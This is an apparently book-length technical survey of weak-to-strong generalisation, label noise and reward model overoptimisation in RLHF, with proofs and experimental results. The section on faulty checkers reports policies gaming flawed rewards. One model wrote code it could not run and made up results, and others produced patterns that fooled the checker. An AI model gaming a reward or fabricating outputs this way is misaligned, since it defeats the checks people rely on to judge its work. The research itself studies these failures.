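Suppose a labeller picks the better of two responses 70% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it labels the same pair three times, the majority is right with probability $0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3$, or 78%. With eleven labels, the probability is 92%. A student that fits all the labels and then picks the more common one is as accurate as the majority.

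A labeller that always prefers the longer answer will give the same wrong label eleven times, and averaging those labels won't remove the error. Different labellers can share errors too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, cites a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

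A deterministic reward model always gives the same pair the same label, so its errors can only average out across different pairs. If it misjudges one pair of summaries and gets nine similar pairs right, a student that treats all ten alike may judge all ten correctly. The voting argument assumes that errors are scattered in this way. It doesn't prove that a real reward model's errors are scattered this way, or that a neural network would treat similar pairs alike.

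### Chess models that outplay their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to predict the next move in human chess games, limiting each model to games by players below a certain rating. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players.

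The two successful models needed a low sampling temperature, and there is a proof of why. With unlimited data and capacity, a model trained by imitation reproduces the average of the players' move probabilities. Its mean reward is the average of the players' mean rewards, which cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most common move, and near zero the model almost always plays that move, which is in effect a vote among the players.

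Suppose players find the best move 40% of the time and spread their other choices evenly over six weaker moves. A model that imitates them accurately also plays the best move 40% of the time, but lowering its temperature to near zero makes it always play that move. If instead 45% of players make the same mistake, the low-temperature model makes that mistake every time.

For the model limited to players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning, as Stockfish estimated it, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Much of the gain came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because stronger players' moves vary less. Random blunders may explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Their measurements of move variety fit this explanation, but three datasets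 are too few to establish it.

The theorem gives no gain for a single deterministic labeller, because the labeller's only choice is also its most common choice and lowering the temperature changes nothing. The theorem also assumes that the student can fit every input separately, which rules out averaging across similar pairs. The chess models probably did average in that way, since most positions after about move 16 occurred only once in the data, but the proof does not cover this.

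### Sources that know different things

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of averaging "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other ways a model can outperform its sources. To test all three, they invented a large set of facts about fictional entities and had simulated experts write about them. They then fine-tuned language models on the text.

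In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it did only about as well as a single expert. The right answer can be the most common one even when each expert is right only 20% of the time, because the wrong answers are spread over many entities. A preference label has only two possible values, so taking the most common label helps only if the labeller is right more than half the time.

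Skill selection works even when non-experts share a misconception, provided that experts write more about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, let $r_a(x)$ be the mean reward of $a$'s answers to question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ the probability that an example of $x$ came from $a$. The student can beat both experts only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

In the tests, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. When a single reward model labels every pair, there are no different experts to choose between. The responses may come from models with different strengths, but any gain from that depends on the responses as well as the labels.

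Skill generalisation means answering questions that no single source could answer. One expert might know where a person works and another where that employer is based, and the model has to combine the two facts. After training on 80,000 two-step examples, a one-billion-parameter model answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Writing out the intermediate step raised the model's score to over 60%.

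This is perhaps the closest to what a developer hopes for from a capable policy, but Abreu and colleagues offer only a stylised argument that a network will learn the combined rule if that is simpler than memorising the answers. The experts in this test also made no errors, so the test does not show that generalisation corrects wrong labels.

### The misfit inequality

Another result needs neither several labellers nor randomness in the labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved it for students that predict a number. Let $f(x)$ be the true value for input $x$ and $t(x)$ the labeller's value. Measure the distance between two functions by their mean squared difference, $d(a,b)=\mathbb{E}[(a(x)-b(x))^2]$. With unlimited data, training finds the function $s$ closest to $t$ among the set $V$ of functions the student can learn.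 Suppose $V$ contains $f$ and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Then

$$d(s,f)\le d(t,f)-d(s,t)$$

The student's error is at most the labeller's error minus the misfit, which is the disagreement between the student and the labeller. If the labeller's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

To prove this, take any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The function $s+\lambda(f-s)$ is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so it belongs to $V$ and cannot be closer to $t$ than $s$ is. Expanding the square gives

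$$2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-t)]+\lambda^2 d(s,f)\ge 0$$

Dividing by $\lambda$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that $\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-t)]\ge0$. Now write $f-t$ as $(f-s)+(s-t)$ and square it:

$$d(t,f)=d(s,f)+d(s,t)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-t)]\ge d(s,f)+d(s,t)$$

In geometric terms, $s$ is the projection of $t$ onto $V$, and the result is a version of Pythagoras' theorem.

Suppose that 0.15 of the labeller's error comes from overrating long answers and 0.10 from unrelated scattered mistakes. A linear student that can represent the effect of length, but not the scattered mistakes, learns the whole length bias and none of the scattered mistakes, so its error is 0.15. A student that can represent both copies the labeller exactly, so its misfit and gain are both zero.

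Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, calculate the exact gain when the student projects the labels onto a linear set of functions. The gain equals the part of the labeller's error that lies outside the set, minus the error the student would have even with perfect labels. If the student's error with perfect labels were 0.12 in the example, its total error would be 0.27, more than the labeller's.

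A developer therefore cannot tell from the misfit alone whether the student has improved. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, labeller and student, so the misfit is 1 in both. In one case the student's error is 1 higher than the labeller's, and in the other it is 3 lower. A developer needs some true labels to tell the cases apart. The number needed depends on how much is still unknown about the true values, not on the student's size.

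Experiments show the same dependence on the assumptions. In Charikar and colleagues' simulations, the student's gain over its labeller almost exactly equalled the misfit. They then used small transformers to label a chemical dataset for a larger transformer. Of the eight students, the one with the lowest value for the labeller's error minus the misfit was also the most accurate, but every student's error exceeded this value, by between 0.04 and 0.17. The larger model could not represent the true values exactly, and the theorem adds error terms for that case.

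The inequality also holds for a deterministic reward model in one simplified setting. Suppose a policy's implied score gaps are linear in its adjustable parameters, and training fits them to the reward model's gaps by least squares. The gaps the policy can imply then form a convex set. If that set contains the true gaps, the policy's implied gaps are more accurate than the reward model's by at least the misfit.

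Real policies don't fit this description. Fine-tuning usually changes parameters throughout the network, and the functions it can reach do not form a convex set. A large policy can also easily represent a preference for length. Even if the policy's implied gaps were more accurate on average over the training pairs, its responses might not be better, because the inequality does not rule out overoptimisation.

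### Choices instead of numbers

Squared error is not the usual loss for preference labels, because they are choices. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to a family of losses that includes KL divergence, and so to classification. For the inequality to hold, the student must minimise the KL divergence of its predictions from the labels, but ordinary training, including DPO, minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

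Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju train a weighted average of $k$ classifiers, which adds an error term of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. With $k=100$, students from the GPT-2 family had a lower test loss than their labeller on all four text datasets. The gain was smaller than the misfit, partly because the students could not represent the true labels exactly. The theorem guarantees only a lower loss, which a student can achieve by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without getting more answers right.

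The theorem also requires label probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This requirement fails if the reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, because its labels then have probability 0 or 1. The divergence that the student is meant to minimise becomes infinite unless the student copies every label with certainty. Using the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the scores as labels avoids this problem, but the student must still be able to represent the truth and unable to represent the reward model's errors.

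Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove a version that does not require convexity or a student that can represent the truth. Their inequality averages over the random variation in training both labeller and student, and has an extra term that vanishes if the student's predictions match the average of all the labellers that could have led to that student. In line with this, they found that students trained on the combined predictions of several labellers had a lower test loss than students trained on one labeller's predictions.

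For a single fixed reward model, that average is the reward model itself. Let $T$ be its mean squared error, $S$ the student's error and $M$ the misfit. The inequality then becomes

$$S\le T-M+2\sqrt{SM},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sqrt S\le\sqrt T+\sqrt M$$

With $T=0.25$ and $M=0.10$, this allows a student error of up to 0.67. The theorem can guarantee an improvement only on average over the reward models a developer might have trained, not for the particular one the developer has.

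### Learning the pattern before the errors

A student that could copy all of the labeller's errors may still not do so if its training stops early or penalises complicated solutions. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes several proofs in which a larger student learns the consistent pattern in the labels before the sparse errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that earlier proofs generally give the student some advantage over the labeller, such as greater capacity, different regularisation or early stopping.

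*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the gain can be large in two-layer networks whose random features stay fixed during training. For one simple kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the labeller's, so cutting the labeller's error tenfold cuts the student's about a hundredfold. Other researchers had already proved a matching lower bound on the student's error, so the scaling cannot be better in that setting. For other targets and stopping times, the gain can be smaller or disappear.

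Early stopping could filter out a deterministic reward model's errors if they are harder to learn than the true pattern. But a preference for length is very easy to learn, so a policy would probably pick it up early. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly summarises recent theory as showing that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows those mistakes to be corrected. None of these proofs establishes which errors a language model learns late in preference training.

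### Fixed errors in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning experiments come closer to the case of a policy and a fixed scorer. They use tasks with known answers, so researchers can add errors to a correct checker and still measure the true reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker gave reversed rewards on 40% of the mathematics questions. A seven-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. The reversals depended on the question, so the policy could not exploit them with a general trick. Not all policies tolerate such errors, and another model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

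In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of long decimals. Random errors in the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers had a similar effect. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code it could not run and make up the result. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how common the rewarded pattern was at the start, and on whether responses containing it tended to be better or worse than average.

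The checker's initial error rate predicted the models' final accuracy poorly. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. Accepting them on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse final accuracy, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using the correct checker for one training step in ten recovered most of the loss in the runs that had levelled off. To prevent a collapse, the researchers had to use it every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the pattern that fooled the flawed checker, which came to accept every response. Since every response then got the maximum score, the policy learned nothing more from the flawed checker's steps, but it kept improving from the steps with correct rewards.

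## Simulations with a known true reward: one round of training

When a program can check the answers, researchers can measure the true reward exactly and see how training with a faulty checker affects it. No program can check summaries or advice this way, and paying people to rate a policy at every stage of training would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a large reward model in place of people.

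### A large reward model in place of people

In this design, the large reward model's scores are defined as the true reward. This "gold" model labels pairs of responses, and a smaller proxy reward model is trained on the labels. The researchers then optimise a policy against the proxy alone and score the policy's responses with both reward models at every stage.

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human comparisons. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses to a broad range of instructions, always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen, and the researchers held back a tenth of the pairs to test the proxies. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate human-written answers.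 They optimised the policy with best-of-n or with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. They shifted all the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's highest-scoring response was a confused answer about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single prompt vary erratically like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

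### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The mean gold reward $R$ then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the size of the early gains and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimisation erodes them.

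The quality ceiling is the top of the curve, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which gives

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R_{\max}=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. At that point the bracket $\alpha-\beta\log d$ equals $\beta$, so

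$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R_{\max}=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$$

Some made-up coefficients illustrate the formulas. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-n reaches a peak gold reward of 1.25 at $d=2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. The KL divergence of best-of-n is about $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the peak is at roughly $n=1{,}400$. Cutting $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.15, raises the ceiling by a third, to 1.67. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold reward peaks at 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. Cutting that $\beta$ by a quarter moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the ceiling by 73%, to 3.09.

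Both curves are fairly flat near the peak. If $x$ is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, then for any coefficients the share of the maximum gain is $2x-x^2$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence relative to the peak | One quarter | Half | At the peak | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

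If these laws hold, a developer who stops at half the optimal KL divergence loses less than a tenth of the possible gain, and getting a much better policy requires changing $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning is weaker. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right near the start. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without this defect, but they either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$.

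Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the true reward. Selecting responses that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the expected true reward by two-thirds of a point. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the proxy's errors on responses unlike its training data. Such responses become more common as the policy moves away from its starting point.

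### What raised the ceiling

Larger proxies gave higher ceilings. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for every proxy size, so the improvement came almost entirely from a smaller $\beta$.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) repeated the design with newer models and a different task, writing short stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit users' votes to pick the better of two stories. It labelled pairs of stories to train proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which then labelled the policy's own stories for online DPO. The researchers rated successive versions of each policy on the Elo scale used in chess, once from the gold judge's verdicts and once from the proxy's.

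The same divergence appeared here. In one run, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1808 to 1971 over 140 training steps while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. By the Elo formula, the gold judge would choose the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. Larger judges again raised the ceiling, even when they were larger than the policy. With judges that gave a verdict directly, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1488 with a judge of the same size, 1549 with an 8-billion judge and 1719 with a 14-billion judge. Among judges that first wrote out their reasoning, the 8-billion one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

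With fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data raised the gold reward. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over 8,000 was much better, so improving the proxies took new comparisons, not just more training. Aouad and colleagues found that the returns to further data diminish steeply.

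Raychev and colleagues' results count against using a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons to predict the ceiling. Their reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct ones at every size, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher gold peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The held-out pairs were human-written stories, and accuracy on those may not carry over to the stories a policy writes after hundreds of updates. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size.

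Short training runs can also mislead. In simulations in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward, at least for the first few epochs. In longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

The KL penalty did not raise the ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable gain in gold reward. Its effect was like stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings, which were mostly defaults. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths, and the weakest gave the highest gold rating. Those runs probably ended before the gold rating peaked, so a weaker penalty just let it rise further.

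Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n (about ten times as much, by Lambert's estimate), so a KL budget that suits one method is wrong for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy reward. PPO at first gained less gold reward per point of proxy reward, but it eventually reached a higher peak. In the toy case with three answers, best-of-n had the higher ceiling, so neither method is better in general.

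### Larger policies gained less but did not peak sooner

Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Both policies reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect the larger one to find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, a measure of how far the policy was exploiting the proxy, was also almost the same. A comparison using a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

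This is the closest these simulations come to a policy that its reward model already scores highly. Such a policy has less to gain from the same reward model, but a given amount of optimisation appears no more likely to harm it. The gain may be smaller because a better policy gives fewer bad responses for optimisation to remove.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are very few, but later researchers have relied a good deal on the result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), a study of repeated rounds of training, cites it to help justify using a single policy of 410 million parameters.

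Work on larger models supports the first half of the finding. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) used tests with known answers in place of a gold model. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Some of that decline may occur because a stronger policy has fewer wrong answers left to correct on these tests. For the 9-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose throughout training, but scores on most reasoning tests levelled off early.

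The second half is less certain. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion one at around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when the run ended at around step 460. This does not directly contradict the 2022 result, because they compared policies by training steps rather than KL divergence. The larger policy may have moved further with each step, although the larger policy in Gao and colleagues' runs moved less. With a judge that gave direct verdicts, the 8-billion policy did not peak until step 450, so policy size may matter more with some reward models than with others.

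### The same rise and fall in DPO

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization also occurs with DPO, even though DPO needs no separate reward model. They trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven strengths of the KL constraint. They had no gold model, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 chose the policy's summary over a human-written one.

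As the constraint loosened, the win rate first rose and then fell. The 6.9-billion-parameter policies with looser constraints often performed best after training on a quarter of the data. Training on the remaining 69,000 or so pairs made them worse, even though the labels came from people.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested two methods related to DPO. SLiC, which stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once it is large enough, behaved much like DPO. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap, overoptimised less. A smaller experiment with a different model and dataset showed the same pattern for DPO and SLiC.

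Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall with $d$ but don't show which formula is right. *RePO* (2025) reports that the reinforcement learning law also fits another direct method well when the policy's average implied gap between chosen and rejected responses replaces $d$.

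In these experiments, the smallest policy overoptimised almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. This need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' 2022 result. A policy trained with DPO is in effect its own reward model, so making it larger also improves the reward model, and larger reward models raised the ceiling in their simulations.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to responses that appear in no preference pair. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If the starting policy makes those two equally likely, any policy that keeps them equal minimises the DPO loss, whether it gives each 50% or gives each 1% and the third response 98%. The proof that DPO has a single best policy requires the pairs to link all the responses, and no real dataset comes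 close to that. When the researchers trained small networks on a single preference pair, the networks shifted much of their probability to sequences outside the training data.

A developer cannot easily tell from the training statistics when this has begun. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's own probabilities ranked preference pairs was almost unrelated to its win rate. Length contributed to the problem, especially for the smallest policy, but correcting for length did not remove the rise and fall.

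### Errors that the gold model shares with the proxy

A gold reward model also makes errors. Gao and colleagues' model scored the answer about potholes above "A sponge", the usual solution to the riddle. When the proxy has the same error, exploiting it looks like a real gain in the simulation. In the toy case, a gold model that also overrated padding would score C above B, and the gold score would keep rising while the answers got worse. Shared errors therefore make overoptimisation look milder, and the quality ceiling higher, than they are.

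The gold model and the proxies probably share some errors. Gao and colleagues built both on the same GPT-3 architecture, and they note that reward models correlate substantially with one another. Aouad and colleagues reduced the overlap by using a gold model based on Meta's Llama and proxies from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 throughout, and their gold judge gave direct verdicts, as did the proxies that did better. When they asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the two kinds of run, it chose those trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, so the direct judges' advantage may partly reflect the gold judge's own biases.

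Lambert describes a variant in which Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one model and scored it with both. Comparing the scores exposes errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half. It does not expose any bias common to the labellers or to the two models, because that bias would affect both scores.

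The best evidence that the curves are not an artefact of the design comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which reports that with human labels for both training and evaluation, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. Simulated labellers gave the same pattern when the researchers combined 13 of them and randomly flipped a quarter of the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) qualitatively reproduces Gao and colleagues' results using open models and proxies trained with 25% label noise.

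In the AlpacaFarm experiments, however, a single GPT-4 labeller produced no overoptimisation, although it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It was far more consistent than people, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent human labels produce worse reward models. Inconsistency can't be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' policies overoptimised even with perfectly consistent labels. Their proxies, though, were all smaller than the gold model. The single GPT-4 labeller also favoured the wrong method. With it, picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than PPO, but with human labels and human judges, PPO won 55.1% of comparisons against a reference model and best-of-1,024 won 50.7%.

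## Repeated rounds of labelling and training

In the simulations so far, researchers trained one reward model and optimised a policy against it once. Developers often repeat this cycle several times, and they use the term "iterated training" for three procedures that differ in where the labels come from. In the simplest, the same frozen reward model labels every round. In another, people or a gold model label fresh responses, and the developer retrains the reward model on those labels. In self-labelling, the policy judges its own responses. Only the labels from people or a gold model add information about the true reward, because they come from outside the loop.

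### Several rounds with a frozen reward model

Suppose each round starts from the last round's policy and measures the KL penalty from there. If every round reaches its exact optimum, the formula for the optimal policy gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0e^{r/\beta}$, then $\pi_2\propto\pi_1e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0e^{2r/\beta}$, and after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

A single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$ gives the same policy. Extra rounds with a frozen reward model therefore have the same effect as weakening the penalty, and they cannot raise the quality ceiling.

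In the toy case with three answers, the first three rounds at a β of 2 raise the mean true reward from 1.80 to 2.00, 2.11 and then 2.14. The fourth round lowers it to 2.13, and by the seventh it has fallen to 2.04. The proxy reward rises in every round.

When the penalty is measured from the previous round's policy, it can also understate how far the policy has moved from the start. Suppose the proxy rewards of the starting policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. Each exact round then moves the policy $s^2/2\beta^2$ nats from the previous one, but after $k$ rounds it is $k^2s^2/2\beta^2$ nats from the start. If each round moves it 2 nats, four rounds move it 32 nats, although the individual moves add up to only 8. Measuring the penalty from the original policy every time avoids this, but then the exact optimum is the same in every round, so a second round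 changes nothing.

Repeated rounds can still help because real rounds stop short of the optimum, and each one samples new responses that earlier training may have missed. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with a frozen reward model. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-corrected win rate rose from 23.1% to 33.6%, 43.4% and then 47.2% over the three rounds. In a separate run, one round of DPO on the starting policy's responses, scored by the same reward model, reached 44.3%. One round thus achieved most of the gain from three, although the researchers did not match the two runs for strength of optimisation.

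### Fresh labels in released models

Several developers have updated the reward model between rounds. According to Shi, Huang and colleagues, OpenAI did so in 2022 for InstructGPT. Its researchers collected responses from their best policy so far, had people compare them, and trained a new reward model on the results. Meta also updated its reward model with new human comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. Anthropic used repeated rounds in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable on high-scoring responses, which were rare in their training data. It restarted policy training from the SFT model each round.

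Such reports are weak evidence of how much renewing the reward model contributes, because developers collect new comparisons, train a new reward model and train the policy further in the same round. They have little reason to pay for a matching run that keeps the old reward model. Researchers have to vary these parts separately to find out which ones matter, and this is much cheaper in simulation.

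### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of labelling and training in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. They trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model on the labels, always from the same initial checkpoint, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. The resulting policy generated the pairs for the next round. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one variant, and repeated some comparisons with 160-million-parameter proxies.

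They varied three things:

- The training data for the proxy could be the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of the same size from all rounds, or all the comparisons pooled.
- The policy could optimise the latest proxy alone, the mean or minimum score of all the proxies so far, or a single proxy made by averaging their parameters.
- Each round's policy could start from the SFT model, from the last policy, or from a point between the last policy and its own starting point.

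When researchers pooled the data across rounds and restarted training from the SFT model each time, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. The gold reward at a given KL divergence also rose, but by less each round. For most variants, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every variant.

Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the SFT model. But by the fourth round, the pooled proxy had four times as much data as the others, and more data by itself tends to raise the ceiling. No run used 4,000 comparisons of the SFT policy's responses alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much of pooling's advantage came from collecting the data in rounds.

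In the variant that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, the proxy had no more data than the first-round proxy, yet it was far more robust to optimisation. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold reward fell below zero, while that of every fourth-round variant in this comparison stayed positive. The improvement must therefore have come from labelling an optimised policy's responses, which fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of overoptimisation.

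Pooling the data worked better than combining old and new proxies. With the small proxies, averaging their scores or parameters did not clearly beat using the latest one alone. With the larger proxies, by the fourth round, optimising the mean or minimum score worked nearly as well as pooling the data.

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the SFT model was safest. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their responses became less varied. Their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even though each round used a new reward model. Starting from a point between the SFT model and the previous round's policy gave steadier progress, particularly with the larger proxy, but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

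This suggests that fresh labels may be more useful for training a replacement policy than for repairing one that already scores near the top of its reward model's scale. An overoptimised policy, like the toy policy that always answers C, may no longer give the responses that a labeller would need to see.

The setting probably exaggerates the difficulty, because Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty close to zero and trained their policies well past the quality ceiling. A policy whose training stops near the ceiling has less to undo. In their conclusion, they stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart from the SFT model.

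### Renewing the reward model more often

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared schedules for renewing the labelled data, using a 9-billion-parameter policy. A much larger reward model, built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, replaced human labellers. It labelled up to 200,000 pairs and also evaluated the final policies against the SFT model.

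In the offline version, all the pairs came from the SFT policy. In the periodic version, the researchers collected 25,600 comparisons at a time from the latest policy, pooled them with the earlier ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy from their starting points. This method did best in the small simulation. In the online version, both models kept training without being reset, and were updated after every 64 comparisons.

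The periodic and online versions both did much better than the offline one with the same number of labels. The best method, a form of online training, needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. It also selected for labelling the pairs on which an ensemble of 100 reward estimates disagreed most, so repeated rounds of labelling and training account for only part of that tenfold saving. The paper's projection of a thousandfold saving at a million labels comes from extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

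The online version shows that a policy can keep improving without going back to the SFT model, but frequent renewal alone was not enough. Earlier online methods had improved for a while and then collapsed, and this one did too until Asghari and colleagues changed the policy update. If the reward model gives response $Y$ a probability $p$ of beating $Y'$, the original update weights $Y$ by $p-\tfrac12$ and $Y'$ by $\tfrac12-p$, which sum to zero. They added a small positive number to both weights, so training slightly favoured the policy's own responses overall. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. They do not explain why it works, and it remains unclear how much of the trouble in continued training comes from a faulty reward model and how much from the optimiser.

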